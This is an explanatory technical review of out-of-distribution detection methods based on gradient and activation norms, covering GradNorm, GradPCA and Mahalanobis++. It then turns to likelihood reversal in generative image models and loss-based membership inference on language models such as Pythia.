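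Huang and colleagues tested GradNorm on a classifier trained on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The OOD images came from four collections: iNaturalist (plants and animals), SUN and Places (scenes), and Textures. The best earlier detector was energy, the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits. Compared with energy, GradNorm lowered the average FPR95 from 71.03% to 54.70%, a gain of 16.33 points, and raised the AUROC from 0.827 to 0.863. It still accepted more than half of the OOD images. On a different network design, DenseNet-121, the gain over energy was 10.29 points.

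The result depended heavily on the choice of layers and norm. Using the gradient of every layer instead of only the output layer's raised the FPR95 to 69.35%, which removed nearly all the advantage. Using the L2 norm instead of the L1 norm made the result up to 22.31 points worse. Detection was also worse with larger networks. Tripling the width of a 101-layer network raised the FPR95 from 55.84% to 66.20%.

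### What is left without the gradient

Both of GradNorm's factors are available after a forward pass, so computing the score doesn't require a gradient. Igoe and colleagues tested how much each factor contributes. They trained networks on MNIST, house numbers or CIFAR-10 and used each of the other two datasets as OOD images, for six pairings in total. They also used the ImageNet test from the GradNorm paper. The table shows average AUROCs for four measures of the output, alone and multiplied by the L1 norm of the activation.

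| Measure of the output | Six small pairings, alone | Six small pairings, × norm | ImageNet, alone | ImageNet, × norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from even spread | 0.935 | 0.906 (GradNorm) | 0.816 | 0.864 (GradNorm) |
| Energy | 0.910 | 0.896 | 0.827 | 0.879 |
| Highest probability | 0.932 | 0.913 | 0.792 | 0.821 |
| Sum of squared probabilities | 0.933 | 0.865 | 0.799 | 0.748 |

On the small pairings, the activation norm lowered every average, but its effect varied widely between pairings. It raised the AUROC of the distance from 0.948 to 0.995 for the CIFAR-10 network against house numbers, and lowered it from 0.811 to 0.735 for the house-number network against MNIST.

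On ImageNet, the norm improved three of the four measures. Energy times the norm beat GradNorm on all four OOD collections and required no backpropagation. Igoe and colleagues suggest that large networks more often give confident outputs for OOD images, so the output alone is less reliable and the activation is more useful.

They also invented a gradient score of their own, ExGrad, to test whether GradNorm's particular loss matters. ExGrad treats each class in turn as the correct one, computes the L1 norm of the gradient and averages these norms using the network's own probabilities as weights. At the output layer this gives

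score = 2 × ‖h‖₁ × Σ_k p_k (1 − p_k)

The last factor is small when the network is confident, so a high score is meant to indicate an OOD image. But on ImageNet, familiar images tend to have larger activations, which raise their scores. For example, a familiar image with ‖h‖₁ = 10 and the confident probabilities from the earlier example scores 1.2. A strange image with ‖h‖₁ = 6 and the hesitant probabilities scores 8.6, so the ranking is correct. If the network is confident about the strange image too, its score falls to 0.7 and the ranking is wrong. ExGrad averaged 0.925 on the small pairings, better than GradNorm, but only 0.694 on ImageNet.

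The conflict between the factors cannot be the whole explanation. The sum of squared probabilities is 1 minus ExGrad's output factor, so it is high when the network is confident and should agree with the activation norm. Yet multiplying it by the activation norm lowered the ImageNet AUROC from 0.799 to 0.748. Igoe and colleagues suspected that ImageNet's much larger number of classes was the cause, but they had no firm explanation.

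Igoe and colleagues also challenged Lee and AlRegib's idea that a large gradient reveals missing features. A network can fit a single image to a target that weights all classes equally without learning anything general about images. They therefore added one labelled training image per class to the loss, so that lowering it would require a working classifier. If missing features were the cause, gradients from the whole network should then have detected out-of-distribution inputs better than gradients from the output layer, but their average AUROC was lower, at 0.787 compared with 0.925.

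The averages make this evidence look stronger than it is, because the gap comes entirely from the CIFAR-10 network, where the whole-network gradients scored 0.505 and 0.502. Both versions averaged 0.93 on the other two networks.

The factorisation shows that an output-layer gradient norm adds no information beyond the activation and the probabilities. It does not cover gradients in earlier layers, whose norms also depend on the intervening weights and activations. It also leaves open whether the gradient's direction is useful, since all of these scores discard it.

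### Detectors with a reference subspace

In *Low-Dimensional Gradient Helps Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) try to use the information that a norm discards. They compute the gradient of the energy, which requires no label, subtract the average training gradient and usually rescale the entries to comparable sizes. They then project the result onto a subspace, which they build in one of two ways. The first uses principal components, the directions along which the training gradients vary most. The second uses the average gradient of each class, which requires class labels but much less computation. For a CIFAR-10 network with 11 million weights, finding 200 principal components took 14 hours on four graphics cards, while finding the ten class averages took about 20 seconds.

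For new CIFAR-10 images, the part of the gradient outside the 200 principal components was on average 8% as long as the whole gradient, compared with 87% for house numbers. A difference in norm cannot produce this gap, because the measure divides by each gradient's norm.

The subspace spanned by the ten class averages took less computation but captured much less of the gradient. Even for new CIFAR-10 images, the part outside the subspace was 68% as long as the whole gradient. Detection was also worse, with an FPR95 of 39.14%, compared with 21.55% for the principal components.

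The finished detector passes the projected gradient to existing methods that normally work on activations, rather than using this share as its score. Some of these methods scale every vector to length one and measure the distance to the nearest training examples, while others train a small classifier on the projected gradients and use its confidence as the score. The classifiers can use the norm as well as the direction, so their results do not show how useful direction is on its own.

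On ImageNet with a ResNet-50 network, the best gradient version had an average FPR95 of 23.03%, compared with 30.70% for the same method applied to activations. Its AUROC was also at least five points above GradNorm's. But the gain over activations came entirely from Places, where the gradient version accepted 0.00% of OOD images. Across the other three collections, the average FPR95 was 30.7% with gradients and 29.8% with activations. With three other network designs, the gradient version's FPR95 on Places was 37% to 57%, though gradients were still 3 to 10 points better than activations on average across all four collections.

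*GradOrth* (Behpour, Doan and colleagues, 2023) needs less data, using ten training images per class for ImageNet and five for CIFAR. It collects the activations that enter the output layer and finds the main directions among them, keeping enough to account for 97% of the activations' total squared length. The score is the norm of the test image's gradient after projection onto the subspace these directions span, and a low score indicates an OOD image.

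Although GradOrth uses a subspace, its score still depends on the gradient's norm. The projection changes only the activation factor of the output-layer gradient, so the score is

score = ‖prediction error‖ × ‖part of h inside the subspace‖

If the error stays the same and the activation doubles in length, the score doubles. Dividing the score by the norm of the whole gradient would cancel the error and leave the share of the activation inside the subspace, which depends only on the activation's direction. Behpour and colleagues reported FPR95s 2.71 to 8.05 points below those of strong earlier detectors, but these gains do not show how much the direction contributed.

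GradCon, an anomaly detector from Lee and AlRegib's research group, uses gradient direction during training. AlRegib and Prabhushankar (2023) describe it as a constraint on gradients. The network learns to reconstruct normal images, and the constraint favours gradients with high cosine similarity to the average of earlier ones. At test time, poor alignment counts as evidence of an anomaly. The reference in each constrained layer is thus an average direction instead of a subspace of several directions. GradCon needs only normal images, but it cannot be added to an already trained classifier.

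### GradPCA and the current position

A more recent detector, *GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025), does remove the norm. It builds on the observation that, in a well-trained classifier, images of the same class have similar gradients. The gradients of familiar images should therefore lie close to a subspace with no more dimensions than there are classes.

GradPCA computes the average gradient of each class from labelled training images and finds the principal components of these averages. It keeps enough components to account for 99% of their variance. For a new image, it takes the gradient of a single number computed from the logits, such as the largest logit, so it does not need a label at this stage. It subtracts the overall average gradient and computes

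score = ‖part inside the subspace‖ / ‖whole centred gradient‖

This score is the cosine of the angle between the centred gradient and the subspace. Suppose the subspace is the plane of the first two coordinates. The vector (3, 4, 1) has a score of 5/5.1 = 0.98, and so does (30, 40, 10). The vector (1, 0, 5) has a score of 0.20 and would count as OOD. Seleznova and colleagues chose this ratio over the length of the part outside the subspace because the angle had been more informative in earlier work on activations.

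They also give a theoretical reason for using a subspace. If gradients change continuously from one image to the next and a subspace contains the gradients of all familiar images, then an image whose gradient has any part outside that subspace must be OOD. However, an OOD image can also have a gradient inside the subspace, and if familiar gradients fill the whole space, the method detects nothing.

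A second theorem allows for small errors in estimating the subspace, but real class averages may be far from exact. They can miss much of a familiar image's gradient; Wu and colleagues found 68% outside such a subspace, though they measured a different gradient. In practice, the threshold has to come from data rather than from the theorem.

Seleznova and colleagues prove that for any fixed detector there is some OOD distribution on which it does no better than guessing, so no threshold can work for every kind of OOD image.

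The GradPCA experiments used two ImageNet networks with the same four OOD collections. One network had 50 layers and was trained only on ImageNet-1k, the usual set with 1,000 classes. The other had 101 layers and was first trained on the much larger ImageNet-21k. The table shows average AUROCs for the three gradient methods and three others. Of those three, DICE keeps only the most important output-layer weights before computing the energy, and kernel PCA finds a subspace in the activations.

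| Detector | Trained on ImageNet-1k only | First trained on ImageNet-21k |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.839 | 0.676 |
| DICE | 0.917 | 0.706 |
| Kernel PCA on activations | 0.787 | 0.788 |
| Wu and colleagues | 0.780 | 0.736 |
| GradOrth | 0.903 | 0.661 |
| GradPCA | 0.902 | 0.821 |

GradOrth scored slightly higher than GradPCA on the first network but lower than energy on the second. Wu and colleagues' method did much worse than in their own tests, which used different networks. Only GradPCA scored above 0.8 on both networks. Over six benchmarks that also included CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it had the highest average AUROC and ranked in the top three almost every time. It also came first on an ImageNet benchmark with a vision transformer, a newer type of image classifier.

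Detectors that don't use gradients still perform best in some of these comparisons. DICE was best on the network trained only on ImageNet-1k, and kernel PCA on activations scored 0.954 to GradPCA's 0.940 on a CIFAR-100 network with broad pretraining.

Seleznova and colleagues attribute much of this variation to that earlier training. On CIFAR-100, methods that model where familiar examples lie did better with general features learned from a large and varied dataset. Several methods that look for unusual behaviour, such as low confidence, did relatively better when the network had been trained only on its own task. They put GradNorm in this second group but did not test it. Their results also suggest that the choice of network can matter as much as the choice between norm and direction. Between the two ImageNet networks, GradPCA's AUROC differed by 0.08 and GradOrth's by 0.24.

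GradPCA needs class labels for the training images and must store up to one gradient vector per class. It also relies on a structure that classification training produces, so it does not transfer directly to a language model that writes free text.

These tests did not include GradNorm, so there is no clean comparison between the norm and the direction of the same gradients. The closest comparison is between two papers' results for 50-layer networks of the same family, both trained only on ImageNet-1k. GradNorm had an AUROC of 0.842 in Huang and colleagues' tests, and GradPCA had 0.902 in Seleznova and colleagues'. Both papers used the same OOD datasets but different in-distribution test images, and GradPCA also used labelled training data, which GradNorm does not. The difference of 0.06 therefore combines the effects of direction, extra data and a different test set.

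## Do activation norms identify out-of-distribution inputs?

An activation's norm separates familiar images from out-of-distribution (OOD) ones in some image classifiers, but which group has the larger norm depends on the network, the layer and the kind of OOD image. Detectors that compare an activation with stored training data often do better if they first scale every activation to length one. They can still miss an OOD image if the classifier never learned the features that distinguish it from familiar ones.

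### Why familiar images should have larger norms

GradNorm multiplies a measure of confidence by the norm of the activation just before the output layer. Other detectors use this norm alone, on the assumption that it is larger for familiar images. The assumption comes from how a classifier computes its logits. The logit for class k, W_k · h, can also be written as

z_k = ‖W_k‖ × ‖h‖ × cos(W_k, h)

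Suppose a classifier has two classes whose weight vectors have length 1, and the activation h has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the first and 0.2 with the second. If h has norm 5, the logits are 4 and 1, and the first class gets a probability of 95.3%. If h has norm 10, the logits are 8 and 2, and the probability is 99.8%. Increasing the norm of h therefore makes the classifier more confident, even if the direction of h stays the same. Yu, Shin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* that cross-entropy training pushes the probability of the correct class towards 1 for every training image, which forces norms up.

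An unfamiliar image should contain fewer of the patterns that the network has learned to respond to, so its activation should have a smaller norm. According to *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025), Park and colleagues (2023) say that the norm is equivalent to a confidence score and is typically smaller for out-of-distribution (OOD) images. Recent detectors still start from this idea. In the tests in *DAVIS* (2026), the mean, standard deviation and maximum of most features were higher for in-distribution (ID) images than for OOD ones.

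However, training increases the activation norm only for training images and doesn't limit it for others, so an unfamiliar object that contains the learned patterns can also produce a large norm. *Beyond Known Objects* (2026) tested a version of the norm that also counts inactive neurons, using a network that locates objects in a scene. This score responded more strongly to unknown objects than the network's confidence did, but it was also high for fragments and edges in the background. In that setting, a large norm indicated something resembling an object, whether or not the object was familiar.

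### FeatureNorm and the choice of layer

Yu and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 and compared its last two blocks, which are groups of layers. OOD images had clearly smaller norms than CIFAR-10 images in the second-to-last block, as expected, but in the last block their norms were large and hard to tell apart from those of CIFAR-10 images. The researchers attribute this overlap to the network's overconfidence.

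The FeatureNorm detector uses the output of a convolutional block, which consists of many channels. Each channel is a grid of numbers showing how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position in the image. FeatureNorm sets negative numbers to zero, computes the L2 norm of each channel and averages these norms. For example, if one channel has the values 3, 4, −5 and 0 and another has the values 0, 0, −2 and 1, their norms are 5 and 1, so the score is 3. A low score indicates that the image is out-of-distribution.

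To choose a block without using OOD images, the researchers cut each training image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffle the pieces. The shuffled image keeps its colours and textures but no longer shows a whole object. For each block, they divide the FeatureNorm of the original image by that of the shuffled version, a ratio they call NormRatio, and average it over the training images. They use the block with the highest average. This was the second-to-last block in two of the three CIFAR-10 networks and the third-to-last in the other.

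With a 28-layer wide network trained on CIFAR-10, FeatureNorm had an average FPR95 of 13.5% over six OOD collections, compared with 28.7% for energy, the best of the earlier detectors. Results varied widely between collections. On the 18-layer network, FeatureNorm accepted 7.1% of house numbers, while energy accepted 30.5%. FeatureNorm did worse on the scenes in Places, accepting 62.5% compared with 43.7% for energy. Yu and colleagues suggest that FeatureNorm works best on images that are visually simpler than the training images, as house numbers are. Places scenes are about as complex as CIFAR-10 images and differ mainly in what they show. The difference in results suggests that the norm partly measures visual complexity.

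On ImageNet, FeatureNorm performed best on average with two network designs but was ineffective with the widely used ResNet-50. The researchers suspect that the normalisation layers in ResNet-50's blocks narrowed the gap between the norms for in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs.

### Norm and angle in the same network

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on Subspace Projection of High-Dimensional Features* (Zhu and He, 2024) compares a norm score with an angle score. In the paper's network, a fully connected layer reduces the dimension of the last convolutional layer's output. The angle score, like GradPCA's, is the cosine of the angle between a vector and a subspace, in this case the convolutional output and the span of the fully connected layer's weights. The norm score is the length of the fully connected layer's output. A low value of either score indicates an OOD image.

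The table shows the average FPR95 over three OOD collections. The last column gives the results of a small classifier that Zhu and He trained on both scores.

| Training images | Angle | Norm | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 13.3% | 20.2% | 0.3% |
| House numbers | 13.7% | 20.9% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 34.8% | 88.7% | 12.1% |

The norm was only moderately worse than the angle when the network had ten classes, but it was nearly useless with the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. Zhu and He suggest that a network extracts features less well when it has more classes. The two scores come from neighbouring layers, so this is not strictly a comparison of one vector's norm and direction. The network also used an unusual loss that pulls each class towards a preset point.

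The last column shows that a norm can add information even when it is a poor detector by itself. For the CIFAR-100 network, combining it with the angle cut the FPR95 by almost two thirds. The classifier that combined them had the advantage of training on images from one of the three OOD collections. But there was also a gain on another collection, a set of resized scenes, where the FPR95 was 35.7% for the angle, 89.2% for the norm and 7.6% for both. Unlike a single threshold on the norm, a trained classifier can learn which norms suggest an OOD input at a given angle.

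### How the Mahalanobis distance works

The Mahalanobis distance takes into account how much activations normally vary in each direction. The detector first computes the average activation μ_c of each class c in the training set. It then computes one covariance matrix Σ for all classes together, which describes how training activations scatter around their class averages. The distance from a new activation h to class c is

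d(h, c) = (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

The detector flags the image as OOD if its distance to the nearest class is above a threshold. Suppose activations have two uncorrelated entries with variances of 1 and 100. An activation that differs from the class average by 3 in only the first entry has a distance of 3²/1 = 9. One that differs by 10 in only the second entry has a distance of 10²/100 = 1, because differences of that size are normal in that entry.

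The method implicitly assumes that every class follows a Gaussian distribution and that all classes share a covariance Σ. If this were true, the norms within a class would all be close to √(tr Σ + ‖μ_c‖²), where tr Σ is the sum of the variances and μ_c is the class mean, because norms concentrate in high dimensions. Müller and Hein found that the norms in SwinV2-B, a vision transformer with 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet, varied far more than the Gaussian model predicts, both within and between classes.

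This variation distorts the shared covariance. Suppose one class has activations of length 10 and another of length 50, and both scatter sideways by 10% of their length. Their standard deviations are then 1 and 5, and the shared standard deviation is √((1² + 5²)/2) = 3.6. An OOD activation 3 away from the first class's average is three of that class's standard deviations away, but less than one shared standard deviation, so it looks familiar. An ordinary member of the second class 5 away from its class's average looks more suspicious, at 1.4 shared standard deviations.

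### Long activations flagged and short ones accepted

Müller and Hein found that in SwinV2-B, images with larger norms had larger Mahalanobis distances, whether they were ID or OOD. They used NINCO, a set of images from outside the ImageNet classes that its creators checked for stray ImageNet objects. Many of these images had fairly small norms in this network, so the detector accepted 58.2% of the NINCO images as ID.

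To test whether the norm was responsible, the researchers multiplied the activations of the OOD images by a constant and left the ID images unchanged. The detector caught every OOD image when they doubled the norms and accepted every one when they halved them. It still accepted them all at smaller norms, including zero, where every image has the same activation vector and the vector contains no information about the image.

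The formula shows how this can happen. If h has length r and direction u, the distance to a class with average μ is

d = r² uᵀΣ⁻¹u − 2r uᵀΣ⁻¹μ + μᵀΣ⁻¹μ

For a direction unrelated to the class average, the middle term is close to zero, so the distance grows with the square of the norm. The average distance between a training activation and its own class average equals the number of entries in the activation, which is 1,024 for SwinV2-B, because each independent direction of variation contributes 1 on average. For the zero vector, only the last term, μᵀΣ⁻¹μ, remains, so the vector is classified as in-distribution if this term is below the threshold for any of the 1,000 classes.

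This also helps explain why the detector can miss images that look easy to catch. Earlier researchers had built 17 tests from synthetic images such as plain black, single colours and noise, which often produce activations with small norms. Müller and Hein counted a test as failed if the detector accepted at least 10% of the test's images. The Mahalanobis detector failed 10 of the 17 tests with SwinV2-B and 14 with another vision transformer.

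The Mahalanobis detector takes a large norm as a sign that an input is OOD, while FeatureNorm takes a small one as the sign. Neither rule is reliable across networks. Müller and Hein found that natural OOD images, such as those in NINCO, often had larger norms than ImageNet images, contrary to the feature-norm hypothesis, while noise images tended to have smaller ones. They note that the evidence for the hypothesis came mostly from simple networks trained for an unusually long time.

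### Scaling activations to length one

The fix, Mahalanobis++, divides each activation by its L2 norm before computing the class averages, the covariance and the distance. The classifier does not change. For SwinV2-B, the FPR95 on NINCO fell from 58.2% to 31.3%, and the detector no longer failed any of the 17 synthetic tests.

The researchers compared the two versions on 44 ImageNet classifiers. The table shows the FPR95 on NINCO for a few of these classifiers and includes results for a nearest-neighbour detector that also uses unit-length activations.

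| Classifier | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 58.2% | 31.3% | 57.2% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 34.6% | 18.4% | 38.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 69.9% | 61.0% | 83.7% |
| ViT-augreg | 31.3% | 35.7% | 67.7% |
| ViT-augreg2 | 69.8% | 45.9% | 64.0% |
| Average of all 44 | 53.8% | 42.9% | 61.5% |

Scaling lowered the average FPR95 across NINCO and four other OOD collections from 42.5% to 34.9%, and it helped 41 of the 44 classifiers. The largest drop, from 95.5% to 44.5%, was for a network trained with a contrastive loss, which compares only the directions of activations. Without this network, the average drop would be about 6.6 points instead of 7.6.

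Scaling can also discard useful information. With ResNet-50, it lowered the FPR95 on the two collections most similar to ImageNet from 75.5% to 65.4%, but raised it on the three less similar ones from 32.2% to 43.0%. Scaling did not always help with synthetic images either, as one vision transformer failed 14 of the 17 tests before scaling and 15 after.

The other two classifiers that did worse overall were vision transformers trained with "augreg", a carefully tuned combination of image augmentation and regularisation. In the base-sized one (ViT-augreg in the table), norms varied little within or between classes and did not correlate with the Mahalanobis distance. Even before scaling, its activations were close to Gaussian and each class's variances were close to the shared ones. Müller and Hein found that the squared relative difference between class and shared variances was 0.05 both before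 and after scaling, while for SwinV2-B it fell from 0.26 to 0.12.

Scaling therefore had little to correct in ViT-augreg. Detection got slightly worse, probably because when familiar images have nearly equal norms, an unusual norm is evidence that an image is out-of-distribution.

ViT-augreg2 started from the same pretrained network but was fine-tuned with different settings. It classified ImageNet slightly more accurately (85.1% versus 84.5%), but its norms varied widely. The unscaled detector accepted 69.8% of NINCO images, up from 31.3%. High accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that a network's norms are regular enough for this detector.

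Other work supports treating the norm separately from the direction. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) fits a flexible probability model to activations instead of a Gaussian for each class. Such a model can classify a perfect picture of a cat as OOD merely because its activation norm is unusually high. Scaling the activations first strongly improved detection of images very different from the training set. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) keeps the directions fixed and adjusts the norms by a tunable amount, chosen using only ID data. This did better than fixed scaling rules in most settings, so the best treatment of the norm can lie between keeping it and removing it.

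### Cosine nearest neighbours

The nearest-neighbour detector in the table scales every training activation to length one and stores it. It scales a new activation the same way and scores it by its distance to the K-th closest stored activation, with K = 1,000 for ImageNet. For two vectors of length one, the squared distance is 2 − 2 × their cosine similarity, so the nearest neighbours are the training images whose activations have the highest cosine similarity to the new one. The detector makes no assumption about the shape of each class.

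The nearest-neighbour detector ignores the norm completely, but it did worse on average than the unscaled Mahalanobis detector, even though differences in norm make the latter less accurate. A likely reason is that cosine similarity weights all directions equally, while the Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to directions in which familiar activations vary little. Comparing each activation with one representative vector per class, also by cosine, gave an FPR95 of 45.9% for SwinV2-B, which was better than nearest neighbours but worse than Mahalanobis++. Mahalanobis++ therefore works partly because it removes the norm and partly because of how it compares directions.

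### Training a network so that its norm is informative

Some methods change training so that the norm becomes a better signal. If a network scales its activations to length one before the output layer during training, it can't become more confident by making them longer, because their original norm no longer directly affects the loss. At test time, the detector uses the norm of the unscaled activations as its score.

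*Simple High Quality OoD Detection with L2 Normalization* (Haas, 2023) found that the raw activation norm was a good indicator of uncertainty when the network was trained on normalised activations, even though that training ignored the norm. Familiar images had larger norms than unfamiliar ones. The norm was much less effective after ordinary training. One plausible reason is that ordinary training inflates norms to raise confidence, which obscures how strongly the learned patterns are present in the image. *T2FNorm* (Regmi, 2024) also normalises activations during training and scores images with the unnormalised ones. It reports better OOD detection without a loss of accuracy on familiar images.

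*BootOOD* (2025) trains for the desired ordering more directly. It blends training examples from different classes to imitate OOD images and trains an extra output to assign smaller norms to the blends than to real examples. These methods need control over training, so they don't work for monitoring a finished network. The ordering also may not hold for OOD images that differ from those in the tests.

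### The "wrong questions" critique

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that activation-based detectors test whether an input's features are far from those of the training data, rather than whether the input comes from another distribution, and that better scores cannot fix this. A classifier learns features that separate its own classes, so an unfamiliar class can produce the same activations as a familiar one if the two differ only in ways that never mattered for that task.

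A classifier trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks) was 95% accurate, but its activations for dogs largely overlapped with those for cats. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537 for detecting the dogs, barely better than chance. Scaling activations to length one cannot separate identical ones, because they have the same norm and direction.

Li and colleagues estimated how much of the error comes from such overlap by training a linear classifier to separate ID activations from OOD ones, using labelled examples of both, which a real detector would not have. They treat the gap between this classifier's AUROC and 1 as error that no activation-based method can remove. On ImageNet-OOD, a collection of classes absent from the standard ImageNet set, the gap was more than 0.05 even for a very large vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data.

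This error is a limit only on linear detectors, so calling it irreducible goes too far. No linear classifier can detect a difference in spread around a shared average, but a norm or a Mahalanobis distance could.

Even when the activations differ, the useful differences may lie in only a few directions. Li and colleagues used both ID and OOD images to find the best set of 32 to 256 principal components. Limiting the Mahalanobis distance to these components raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the components that worked best for one OOD collection made detection worse on others, so a builder cannot choose them without knowing what kind of OOD image to expect.

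Müller and Hein attribute the success of Mahalanobis++ to a better Gaussian fit, but another experiment by Li and colleagues complicates that explanation. They gradually replaced the measured covariance of ResNet-50 activations with one that treats all directions equally. As the fit to familiar images grew worse, detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. The two results are compatible because the scaling in Mahalanobis++ changes the activations as well as the covariance, but a better fit to familiar data does not by itself guarantee better detection.

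The critique also covers confidence, which the feature-norm hypothesis links to the norm. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so a classifier's confidence in any one label is reasonably low. These images are in-distribution, but confidence-based scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. If the norm follows confidence, it will also separate them poorly.

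Whether an activation counts as unusual depends on which property the detector measures, as an example from Li and colleagues shows. Vectors with d independent Gaussian entries of mean 0 and variance 1 have norms that cluster near √d. The zero vector is therefore highly atypical by its norm, although the average of its entries is exactly the expected value of 0. The vector (1, 1, …, 1) has a norm of exactly √d, but its entries average 1, while those of a sample would average close to 0.

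One response is to add an "anything else" class during training. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly assigned bottles and cans to the extra class, since they resemble cups, but failed to do the same for hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

Another response is to train on broader data. Li and colleagues agree that this generally helps, but caution that the pretraining data sometimes includes the supposedly unfamiliar classes. In Müller and Hein's tests with Mahalanobis++, SwinV2-B pretrained on ImageNet-21k had an FPR95 of 31.3% on NINCO, compared with 52.2% for a version trained only on the standard ImageNet set.

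Despite this critique, these detectors can still work in some cases. With the broadly pretrained SwinV2-B, Mahalanobis++ accepted only 1.6% of the plant and animal photographs in iNaturalist as in-distribution, but it accepted 62.0% of the images in SSB-hard, whose classes are closer to ImageNet's.

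## Do loss and gradient norm show which data a model has seen or memorised?

Training lowers a model's loss on its training examples, and the gradient shrinks too, because confident predictions give small gradients. A low loss or a small gradient norm is therefore some evidence that a model has seen an example, but the evidence is weak because simple, repetitive or common material also has a low loss, even if the model never trained on it. With some image models this effect is so strong that unseen images have a lower loss than the training images.

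### House numbers that look more familiar than the training images

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow, a generative model that computes exact likelihoods, on the CIFAR-10 photographs. On average, Glow assigned higher likelihood to images from SVHN, a collection of house numbers, than to new CIFAR-10 images. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 logarithm of the density divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. The SVHN images averaged 2.39 bits per dimension and the new CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46. Each image has 3,072 values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image.

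The same thing happened with a Glow model trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, and with two other kinds of generative model. The order was wrong throughout training, and averaging the likelihoods of five models did not correct it. But a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood than house numbers. Bomatter and colleagues later measured this one-way reversal as an AUROC of 0.105.

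A simple model shows how it can arise. Let a model's density be Gaussian, with d independent entries of mean 0 and variance 1. Then

log p(x) = −½‖x‖² − (d/2) log 2π

The likelihood depends only on the norm, and it is highest for the zero vector. Suppose images from another collection have the same mean but a variance of 0.8. Their average squared norm is 0.8d instead of d, so their log-likelihood is 0.1d higher on average. For 3,072 entries, the difference is 307, even though the model has never seen such images.

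Nalisnick and colleagues applied a similar approximation to a restricted version of Glow. Images of house numbers have nearly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images, but 11% to 21% less variance, depending on the colour channel. The approximation therefore predicts a higher likelihood for house numbers, whatever weights the model has learned. To check this, they moved the pixels of both datasets towards mid-grey, which lowers their variance, and both likelihoods rose. Images of one constant colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.59 bits per dimension.

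### Complexity and typical sets

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues attribute the reversal to complexity more generally (*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, 2019). A simple image gets a high likelihood from almost any image model because its pixels are easy to predict from their neighbours. Serrà and colleagues corrected for this by compressing each image with an ordinary compression program and using the compressed size as an estimate of its complexity, as described in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021).

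The corrected score is the model's bits per dimension minus the compressor's, and a high score indicates an unfamiliar image. If the model needs 2.4 bits for a house number and 3.5 for a photograph, while the compressor needs 3.0 and 6.0, the scores are −0.6 and −2.5. The house number now looks less familiar, as it should. Serrà and colleagues found that this score matched or outperformed existing detectors. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that image complexity also strongly affects the likelihoods of diffusion models, a newer type that generates images by removing noise.

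A follow-up paper, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019), gives another explanation. Samples need not fall where the density is highest. In the Gaussian example, the density is highest at zero, but nearly all samples have a norm close to √d. The region where samples fall is called the typical set. An image can therefore have a very high likelihood and still be unlike anything in the training data.

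Typicality scores use this reasoning and flag unusually high likelihoods as well as low ones. In the paper's experiments, they detected the unfamiliar images in several of the hard cases, but they don't always work, as Bomatter and colleagues found with celebrity faces.

### Calibrating the loss for each example

Membership inference means deciding whether an example was in a model's training data. The simplest test flags an example as a member if its loss is below a threshold. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.5 per token on a standard software licence it never trained on, and 3.0 on a diary full of unusual names that it did train on. The test would wrongly rank the licence as more likely to be a member than the diary.

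Calibration compares the loss with what it would have been without training on that example. The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), from *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), does this with reference models, which resemble the target model. Some of them train on the example and others do not. The attack fits one Gaussian to the losses of each group and computes

score = p_in(target's loss) / p_out(target's loss)

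Suppose the diary's loss averages 3.0 in reference models that trained on it and 3.4 in those that did not, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. If its loss in the target model is 3.05, the ratio is about 400, which is strong evidence that the target model trained on the diary. If the licence's loss averages 0.49 in models that trained on it and 0.50 in those that did not, with the same standard deviation, a loss of 0.50 in the target model gives a ratio of about 1, which is no evidence either way.

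Other methods approximate this correction with less computation. One subtracts the loss of a single other language model, and another divides the loss by the compressed size of the text, much as Serrà and colleagues corrected likelihoods. A third, Min-k%, averages the loss over only the least probable tokens, assuming that unseen text contains more improbable tokens.

### Results on language models

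*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri et al., 2024) tested five such attacks on the Pythia language models. Pythia's training data, the Pile, was public, so the researchers knew which texts the models had trained on. The table shows AUROCs for the largest model, which has 12 billion parameters.

| Source of text | Loss | Loss minus another model's loss | Loss divided by compressed size |
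|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.516 | 0.579 | 0.524 |
| General web pages | 0.516 | 0.582 | 0.517 |
| GitHub code | 0.678 | 0.559 | 0.690 |
| Whole Pile | 0.513 | 0.558 | 0.515 |

Duan and colleagues give two main reasons why the results are so close to chance. Language models usually train on each text about once, among a vast number of others, so each text has little effect. Unseen texts also share many phrases with training texts. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in unseen Wikipedia samples also occurred in the training data, as did 76.9% of those in unseen GitHub samples.

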